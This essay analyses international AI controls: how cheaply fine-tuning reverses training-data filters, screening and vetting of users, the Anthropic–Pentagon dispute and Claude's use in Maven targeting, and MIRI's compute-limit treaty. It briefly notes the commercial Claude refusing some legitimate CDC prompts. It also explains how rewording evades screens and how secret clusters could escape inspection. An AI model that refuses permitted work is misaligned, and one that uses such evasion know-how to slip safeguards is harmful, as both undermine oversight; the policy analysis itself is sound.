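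Filtering made every model worse at filling in viral proteins and hardly affected its work on other proteins. The damage grew with model size. But when the largest models predicted how mutations would affect viral proteins, most of the loss from filtering was in retroviruses, and predictions for the influenza family barely changed.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, until each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. For the largest model, this took between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They estimated that this much computation takes 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, and costs $47 to $79.

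The $80 repair and the 7,000-fold slowdown are compatible because they describe different situations. Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold figure shows how little medicine a model learns when its training data contains no medical text. Maiwald and colleagues' $80 repair shows how fast a model learns once someone gives it the missing data. Attackers don't have to keep training on filtered data, so the slowdown would not hinder them.

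Rathi and Radford also ran a retraining test, in which the advantage of filtering shrank. Undoing their best filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the comparison with models of about 1 billion parameters, again using medicine. A model trained on filtered documents matched an ordinary model's loss on medical research articles after retraining on 100,000 tokens of them, about the length of a novel. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents raised this to 230,000.

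Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to slow relearning. Once every 50 steps of pretraining, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had filtered out. Relearning then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone, but still only 0.010 percent of the tokens used in pretraining.

The cost of Maiwald and colleagues' repair makes more sense beside the cost of the original training. A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on about 315 billion tokens, so pretraining took roughly

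6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3.15 × 10¹¹) = 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Recovery compute works out to 0.25 to 0.42 percent of pretraining compute. On the study's own assumptions about chip speed and price, pretraining would have cost about $19,000, so recovery was cheap partly because the model was cheap to train. If the same share applied to a run at MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, recovery would cost about $8,000 to $14,000. This is only an illustration, because the share is not constant. Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it fell.

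The share also varies enormously between studies.

| Study and method | Parameters | Subject removed | Data used in retraining | Share of the original training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter with suppression | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens | 0.010% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, document filter | 6.9 billion | Threat-related biology | 305 million tokens (the whole attack) | 0.06% |
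| Maiwald and colleagues, protein filter | 3 billion | Viral proteins | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 0.25–0.42% |
| Shilov and colleagues, strict document filter | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens | About 2.5% |

These figures can't be used to rank the filters, because the researchers defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages but retrained and tested them on research articles. Some of the quick recovery may therefore come from learning how research articles are written, which is easier than learning medicine. Still, even the largest share in the table is small compared with what training a new model would take. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already had suitable data.

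By comparison, the scientists of 1946 expected that reversing nuclear denaturing would take between some months and three years. Reversal took less than a day on one chip for the 3-billion-parameter protein model, and would take only 11 to 18 days on a server with eight such chips even for the hypothetical model at MIRI's ceiling. Rival states would have little time to respond and would probably not notice the work, since a server is far easier to hide than a separation plant.

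### Abilities that survive a filter

Some dangerous uses don't require the model to know the facts beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well because filtering had removed facts about biology but not the ability to read. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

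O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model. This is fair when the answer is in one abstract, but less convincing when the user needs help combining a hundred papers, which is the sort of work people want frontier models to do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available but advises developers not to rely on it alone, partly because of this weakness.

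According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filters also seem more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, which a developer can find and delete. A tendency such as writing abusive text doesn't depend on precise facts, and models trained without toxic material are sometimes easier to manipulate into producing it.

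Hacking relies mostly on general skill, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists cybersecurity attack and defence as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering can work. Roland and colleagues included a cybersecurity module, but they trained it on research papers and tested how well the model predicted more such papers. Deleting such papers would probably do little to stop a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds flaws by reading code. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for any method to separate wanted from unwanted abilities cleanly when the two overlap substantially.

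No one has published a comparable test on a frontier model either. By the same formula, the models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP each, less than a fortieth of MIRI's ceiling. Several leading developers filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that one published test of a filter on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, found the filter ineffective. A larger model might also infer some of the missing facts from the remaining training data, which the small models in these experiments could hardly do.

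### A lone user and a state

Besides paying for computing, an attacker who wants to undo a filter needs the missing data and someone who knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the main bottleneck. The WMDP questions and documents, a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Collecting truly dangerous material would require experts whom a lone poisoner is unlikely to have.

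Data is less of an obstacle for models of proteins and genomes, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. An attacker did not need the exact virus of interest. After fine-tuning on related species for less than one hour of H100 time, Evo 2 could predict the genetic sequence of a species not in the fine-tuning data as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training.

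Fine-tuning on more distant relatives was much less useful. When Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus, the next larger biological group, 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on the rest of one virus family made no significant difference to the model's performance on that genus. Restricting access to the most dangerous sequences could therefore make a filter more durable, if the restriction also covered their close relatives. But filtering may not have removed all of the knowledge. Wei and colleagues used a simple statistical model to predict the effects of mutations from Evo 2's internal numbers, without fine-tuning Evo 2.

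A filter is therefore a reasonable condition for releasing weights to the public. It would stop people who download a model and only ask it questions, and it would slow down those who lack data or expertise. It would do less against an organised group because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more.

A state with a weapons programme already has biologists, laboratories and its own records, and it may be able to order a company on its territory to hand over the unfiltered version of a model, so a promise to filter training data would do little to reassure its rivals. If an agreement limited large training runs but exempted those that left out dangerous biology, a state could train a large model under the exemption, let inspectors confirm that it contained no weapons knowledge, and then train it on the omitted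 biology using a few machines that the inspectors had no reason to visit.

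## Drawing the line at use: who may use a model, and for what

Developers who cannot remove a dangerous ability from a model can still try to control who uses it and for what. Pharmacists similarly require a prescription for strong painkillers, which are equally dangerous in anyone's hands. An international agreement could require AI companies to do this. It could also forbid governments and individuals from using AI for certain purposes, whatever the companies do.

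### How a developer sorts its users

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude with a usage policy, special training and automatic screening, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. These safeguards do not remove the model's underlying abilities.

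The usage policy is a contract in which customers promise not to use Claude for certain applications. A contract can be as specific as its drafters want. It could allow a bank to test its own computers for weaknesses but not a competitor's. But it restrains only people who intend to keep their promises, and someone planning a poisoning will agree to the terms anyway. Against such people, the policy is mainly useful because it gives the company grounds to close their accounts.

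Developers can train the model itself to decline some requests, for example by rewarding it during fine-tuning for refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. The model then has to judge each new request from the text it is given, which may not be enough. A poisoner can claim to be a nurse and ask about the lethal dose of a medicine in the same words a real nurse would use.

Screening adds a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads requests and answers and gives them a risk score. If the score is high enough, the operator can block the answer or have an employee review the account. The operator can tighten the screen without retraining the main model. It can also search for patterns across many requests, which can help reveal a user who has divided a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces, as the group in Yemen did.

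Identity checks give the operator information that the text of a request cannot. If the operator knows that a request for a working exploit comes from a hospital's security team, and that the flaw is in the hospital's software, it can relax the screen for that user and keep it strict for everyone else.

Without such an arrangement, safeguards can hinder the people an exemption is meant to protect. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government and outside partners to let the agency use the model in a way that suited its work. A doctoral student or a small clinic might give up, because they are less able than a national health agency to get a company's attention.

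### Wider access for vetted defenders

Vetting is particularly useful in software security, where the same bug report can help one person repair a flaw and another exploit it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a model of similar ability. Anthropic also briefed officials at several government agencies before sharing the model outside the company, and later gave government partners access.

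OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is open to a wider group. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their security teams. Accepted users get fewer refusals when they do security work. By September 2026, Anthropic had also moved beyond a single restricted release and was offering both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Such schemes are better at establishing who a user is than what the user will do. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Mythos by about mid-April. The NSA both protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones. An identity check can confirm that a request comes from the NSA, but not which of these jobs it is for. Vetting that keeps criminals away from a model may therefore do nothing to reassure a rival government.

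It is also hard to tell how many legitimate researchers these schemes turn away. The companies hold the records, and even they cannot always know whether a rejected applicant was legitimate. Researchers who find the process too slow may never apply. A low rate of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a scheme serves most of the people it should.

### A million false alarms

Screening is difficult partly because innocent requests can far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose people send a model a billion requests, of which 100 are malicious. A screen that catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the innocent ones would flag 99 malicious requests and about a million innocent ones.

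| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent requests | About 1,000,000 | About 998,999,900 | 999,999,900 |

The screen catches nearly all the malicious requests, but only about one flagged request in 10,000 is malicious. Innocent requests outnumber malicious ones ten million to one, so even a tiny error rate on innocent requests produces far more false alarms than there are malicious requests.

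The operator could ask employees to review every alarm. At five minutes each, this would take about 83,000 hours, or some 46 people working full time for a year. Blocking all the flagged requests would take less work, and would stop only one legitimate request in a thousand. But it would affect some professions far more than others. Security researchers and toxicologists, unlike most teachers, ask questions every day that look like attempts to make a weapon. If 10 million of the requests came from people in such fields, and their requests set off nearly all the false alarms, the screen would stop about one in ten of their legitimate requests.

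A second screen would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would reduce the million false alarms to about 1,000 and keep 98 of the 99 malicious requests, so roughly one alarm in eleven would be genuine. In practice the mistakes are likely to be related, because if the first screen wrongly flags a vaccine researcher's question, the second probably will too. Identity checks are valuable because they add new information instead of examining the same text again.

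The 99 percent figure may also be too high, because a malicious user can reword a blocked request. If each version had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 versions would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An operator can reduce this chance by closing accounts after a few suspicious attempts, but it would then also close more accounts that belong to innocent users.

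A large number of alarms on a company's servers is therefore very weak evidence of misuse. An international agreement that required requests to be screened could still prevent a good deal of harm by criminals. It would be much less useful for catching a government that ran its own model, because that government would control the screening.

### A use line written into a military contract

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a company could limit a government's use of its model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Its terms were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous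 warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". It was pressing four leading AI companies to accept those terms, including for weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

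The company had a different reason for each. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. That objection might weaken as models improve. Better models would not resolve the objection to mass surveillance, because Anthropic believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not rule all of them out.

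The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would need to call the company in real time to get an exception. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. Even so, Michael's concern is reasonable for any use rule with exceptions, because an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a company's lawyers.

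On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

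The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, replied under oath that the Pentagon misunderstood how Claude runs in classified systems, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a commentary on the case. The models ran on isolated systems that the company could not reach. The government had no evidence to the contrary, and Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model.

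Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts either. Claude Gov included a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the company had no access to the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. Lin described the usage limits as "purely contractual". If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else.

This is a discouraging precedent for international inspection. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, yet the company could not check whether its customer was keeping to the contract. Few governments would show a foreign inspector records that they withheld from a cleared domestic supplier.

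### Two courts and two meanings of risk

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled for the company in the California case. The law in that case concerned the risk that an adversary might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She found no sound basis for believing Anthropic would do so, and concluded that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. MeriTalk reports that the ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but left the Pentagon free to lawfully choose a different supplier.

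The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, ruling 2–1 under a 2018 law on government purchasing (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it failed to perform some function, even with good intentions.

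Anthropic lost even though it had no remote off switch, because the majority also considered future versions. A deployed copy of Claude does not change, but the Pentagon will eventually need a better one, and Anthropic decides how to train it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas raised this at the hearing in May, saying that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today". A developer that cannot enforce its terms on a deployed model might still train the next version to refuse uses that those terms prohibit.

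Testing might not settle the matter, at least in the government's view. Huamani's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’* (2026) reports that government lawyers in the California case argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Lin was unimpressed, since this is true of every supplier's models. But the argument suggests that a government offered a foreign model with built-in restrictions under an agreement might worry that the model also had restrictions nobody had mentioned.

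Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the Washington ruling. She thought the law required deliberate and deceptive subversion, and was not meant for a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force, while the one Lin struck down does not.

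Meanwhile, the Pentagon has found other suppliers. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's and Google's models were replacing Claude on classified networks. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90 percent of the classified AI work had left Anthropic by September. In October, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations. Palantir has an interest in reassuring its military customers, but the change was still strikingly fast.

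Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon had broken Anthropic's two prohibitions or whether they were wise, but the dispute shows that one company's restrictions on use can achieve little against a government with other suppliers. An agreement between states would avoid part of this problem. If the United States ratified a ban on some use of AI and made it binding in domestic law, that use would become unlawful, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude it whichever company supplied the model.

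### What Claude did in the Maven system

The best-known military use of Claude was in the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to help the armed forces make sense of large amounts of classified data. Claude was embedded in Maven during the war with Iran that began in February 2026, according to Washington Post sources cited in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They said Maven provided targeting in real time and helped decide which targets to strike first. A BBC report, reprinted in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), also says the Pentagon used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence.

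According to these reports, Claude was part of a system that helped to choose targets, but they do not establish which steps it performed. It may have summarised documents for an analyst, ranked possible targets, or both. The public also does not know how often officers rejected Maven's suggestions, or what they checked before accepting one.

The uncertainty matters because some of the strikes went badly wrong. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. In June, according to The Next Web,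 Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

If a human did make each decision, the use of Claude in Maven probably did not count as lethal autonomous warfare under Anthropic's terms. But human decisions can involve very different amounts of judgement. One officer approving 1,000 targets in a day would have about 86 seconds for each, while a staff of a hundred dividing the same targets could spend more than two hours on each. A ban on autonomous weapons would treat both cases alike unless it specified what the human had to do, and an outsider watching the strikes could not tell them apart.

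### What a purpose rule for AI would say

An AI agreement could adopt a purpose rule like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The rule might forbid anyone from training, adapting or running an AI system to develop a weapon that the user may not lawfully possess. Each party would have to make this a crime on its own territory.

Such a rule would handle several awkward cases sensibly. It would cover an armed group designing missiles under an arms embargo and anyone using a specialised program like MegaSyn to design nerve agents, but not the plutonium research at Los Alamos. It would also not go out of date as models improved, because it would not mention their size or abilities.

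The chemical convention's list of permitted purposes would be hard to copy for AI, because the list would have to cover most of the economy and be updated every month. Negotiators would more likely list the forbidden purposes and accept that a government might find a dangerous use they had left out.

They would also need to decide what counts as evidence of purpose. Quantity is much weaker evidence for models than for chemicals, so the evidence would come mostly from how a model is set up and used, such as its fine-tuning data, a connection to a weapon's control system or, where inspectors could see them, records of requests.

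Existing AI law is of limited help as a template. The European Union's AI Act has many rules that depend on how people use a system, but it excludes defence entirely, as Constantin points out. This lets lawmakers regulate hospitals and employers without having to agree on military uses. An agreement meant to reassure rival states has to cover military uses, because those worry them most.

### Limits on what states do with AI

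Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting states' behaviour instead of their capabilities. A limit on capabilities restricts what a state may own, such as missiles above a certain range, while a limit on behaviour lets it keep the technology but restricts what it may do with it. This approach is attractive for AI because the parties would not have to separate civilian models from military ones. In principle, they would not have to inspect data centres either, so they could avoid the risk of exposing secrets that makes widely integrated technologies so difficult to inspect.

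Weapons in space are a useful comparison. Negotiators failed to ban anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because peaceful spacecraft could also destroy satellites. In 2022 the United States instead pledged not to destroy satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles. It did not have to give up any missiles or prove what its spacecraft were for. Other countries could easily detect a violation, because destroying a satellite scatters debris they can track.

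Governments and campaigners have proposed several similar limits on military AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons designed to attack people, along with those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restricting the rest. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither limit requires a government to give up general-purpose AI, so an army that accepted both could still use a frontier model to translate documents or organise supplies.

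These limits vary in how easily others can check them. The nuclear commitment concerns the inside of a command system, which a government would be very reluctant to show a rival. It may still hold, because no leader has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. Armies have more reason to break a ban on autonomous attacks, since letting drones act faster than a human could may give them an advantage. A promise about behaviour is much less reassuring when breaking it is tempting and hard to detect.

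Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance protects Americans, which makes sense in a contract with the American government, but an international agreement could hardly protect only one country's citizens. A broader ban would require each government to limit its surveillance of its own people. Other countries would gain little security from this, and the governments that most wanted such surveillance would be the least likely to sign.

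### When violations come to light only after the harm

Critics of use-based limits object that a violation becomes visible only after it happens. Inspectors enforcing a limit on missiles can detect a violation while the missiles are still in the factory, but a state relying on a promise not to misuse AI may have no warning until an attack disables its power grid.

This objection is stronger for some uses than for others. Speed limits also work mainly by punishing drivers after they speed, and they slow traffic because most drivers expect to be caught eventually. Rules on surveillance or autonomous drones could work similarly if other states could detect violations and respond to them. A government would repeat these activities for months or years, so exposing the first violations could still prevent most of the harm. But with a contagious biological weapon, the first release might do most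 of the harm.

Some time may also pass between the misuse of a model and the harm. A group that gets help designing a missile still has to buy parts, then build and test it, and each step gives police or intelligence agencies another chance to notice. Existing controls on materials can therefore support a ban on using AI to design weapons. Cyberattacks leave less time, because a model can write an exploit and use it the same afternoon.

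A more serious difficulty is that investigators may be unable to tell from the harm that anyone used AI. After a chemical attack, they can examine victims' symptoms and take samples from the ground, but a building destroyed on a model's recommendation looks the same as one that a human analyst selected. The public knows that the military struck the school in Minab, but months later it still did not know what part Claude had played. Finding this out about a foreign army would usually be harder.

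Negotiators could respond by choosing rules whose violations are visible without knowing how the attacker made the decision. An agreement not to attack hospitals' computers, for example, would apply equally to human hackers and AI agents. Investigators would have to identify the attacker, which can be difficult, but they would not need to prove which model wrote the code. But such a rule restricts only particular kinds of harm and barely limits the growth of military AI, so it suits governments that fear specific attacks better than those that fear AI itself.

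An agreement could also require armed forces to record who approved each strike, what information they had and how long they took to decide. A government accused of a violation could then show investigators the relevant records, and honest governments might accept the requirement as protection against false accusations. A dishonest government could alter the records or refuse to produce them, though refusing would give others a reason for suspicion.

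### When anyone can download the weights

Screening, identity checks and account closures work only while the developer controls the model, and that control ends once the weights are public. The developer can still attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, but usually cannot see whether people obey it.

Anthropic also had no access to the Pentagon's copies of Claude. But it was dealing with only one department and had a contract with it. Anthropic could also withhold the next version, which gave it some influence over a customer that wanted the most advanced models. A person who downloads an open-weight model needs no relationship with its developer, and can download the next version too.

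Limits on hosted models also become less effective as open-weight models catch up. Suppose a company lets only vetted laboratories use its model for a dangerous kind of biology, and a year later another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The first company's identity checks would then inconvenience its honest customers and have little effect on anyone else. The restriction would have given defenders a year to prepare, much as early access gave Project Glasswing's partners time to repair software.

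A purpose rule in a treaty would still apply to people running open weights on their own machines. Prosecutors could charge a poisoner who had used such a model, relying on files from a seized computer or evidence of chemical purchases, even if no company had a record of the requests. But the controls that prevent misuse need an operator to apply them. An agreement that relies on those controls therefore has to govern the release of weights as well as their use.

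## Drawing the line at development: does indistinguishability require it?

Before anyone can use a model or download its weights, a developer has to train it. An agreement could therefore step in earlier, by restricting training and the research behind it. One argument for doing so starts from the difficulty of telling uses apart:

1. Nobody can tell peaceful uses from dangerous ones by examining the model.
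2. An agreement between rivals needs a line that outsiders can check.
3. Outsiders can check how a developer builds a model more easily than how people use it.
4. So the agreement has to restrict development, whatever the model is for.

All three premises are partly true, but together they support a weaker conclusion than this one.

### When rivals need to check

The best-supported claim is that the models themselves are hard to sort into civilian and dangerous, since neither examining the weights nor filtering the training data gives a rival much assurance. But use also leaves evidence outside the model, such as in an operator's records. The difficulty of sorting models is therefore a good reason not to write a list of permitted models, but a weaker reason not to ban particular acts.

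Rivals need a line they can check when each would gain by secretly crossing it. Otherwise, they can often manage with a line they can't check. For example, a government benefits from outlawing the use of AI to make nerve agents even if it can't inspect how other countries enforce the same law. Most states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention even though it has no standing inspectors, but its history shows that such an agreement gives little reassurance about a rival's secret programme.

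How much checking is enough is partly a political choice. Daley describes how opponents of a complete nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how much it would help a country cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Daley expects similar arguments about how large an undeclared AI training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly. Some objections will expose real defects, and others will come from people who want no agreement at all.

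### A limit that ignores purpose

MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed example of a restriction on development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the text and a commentary. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions by its technical body.

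| Activity | Rule in the draft | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | That no run this large is taking place |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site | The size of the run, and that its code uses only techniques on an approved list |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free | Nothing |
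| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | The size of the run |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites | Where the chips are, and whether they are training a model or running one |
| Research towards more capable general-purpose AI | Restricted | What researchers are working on |

None of the numerical limits depends on what a model is for. Inspectors count operations and chips, and the count is the same for a medicinal chemist's model as for a missile designer's. The research rules are likewise meant to depend on which methods people are improving, not on what they hope to do with the results. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their motive. The American plan of 1946 treated unauthorised uranium mining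 in much the same way.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead, which inspectors can measure. A numerical limit also leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "dangerous AI". They cite as a precedent the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

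The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. On the draft's fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model in secret, but would need much longer to train a forbidden one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

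### What everyone gives up

A rule that ignores purpose restricts good purposes along with bad ones. The chemist, the teacher and the weapons designer could all keep using existing models, but none would get better general-purpose ones. If the draft had come into force when MIRI published it, Anthropic probably could not have trained Mythos Preview. No one would have had to keep attackers away from a model that could write exploits so well, but software maintainers would not have received its reports of flaws in every major operating system and browser.

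Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities and the American lead in AI, and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these losses because they think the alternative is a race that could end in human extinction. The draft allows exceptions for some specialised work but includes no general right to develop AI for peaceful purposes. A country hoping to catch up with the leaders could no longer do so by training larger models.

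The draft also leaves much misuse unaddressed. The group in Yemen used a model that already existed, and people who have downloaded open weights could keep running them. Small amounts of fine-tuning would also remain unrestricted. Undoing the filter on Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model took at most 0.42 percent of its training computation. The same share of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run would be 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the draft's reporting threshold.

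The draft is mainly about loss of control, so this is not an oversight. But it matters for the argument from indistinguishability, which usually begins with someone designing a weapon, because a limit on future training can't stop a weapons designer who already has a good enough model.

### Data centres are visible, research is not

The claim that development is easier to check than use is most convincing for the largest training runs. Scher and colleagues expect that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because of its size and power demand. They think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only maker of a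 machine needed to produce them.

After inspectors find a data centre, they still have to tell training from inference, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of some of the declared work. Chips that could securely report their own activity may take two to five years to develop, so the draft relies at first on inspectors with physical access. If inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch the chips off. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden run after someone has copied the finished model, the discovery is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning.

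Research is much harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s. MIRI's draft would let anyone own the equivalent of 16 H100s without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

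Many ideas that work well in small experiments disappoint at large scale, and some good ideas show little promise until someone tries them at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design change makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher working in secret with eight chips could easily overlook the change, and could not confirm its value without a run large enough for inspectors to notice. A ceiling on training would therefore slow some research even without a separate ban on it.

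Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce such a ban. Whistleblowing is among the most promising, and governments could pay for it. The American securities regulator gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and use software to search a company's code for forbidden work. If a permitted training run used an unfamiliar technique, inspectors could ask where it came from. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

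Several of these measures could be abused. As Scher acknowledges, a government allowed to search researchers' computers and read their drafts for signs of illegal AI work could use the same powers against political opponents. A research ban would also burden some people who have nothing to do with frontier models.

### The question of purpose returns

Developing a new AI model now partly consists of running existing models to do research, which makes the boundary between development and use less clear. METR, an evaluation group, estimated that AI accounted for 80 percent of a recent acceleration in research at Anthropic. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below 50 percent, because the company would also have given its researchers more computing power.

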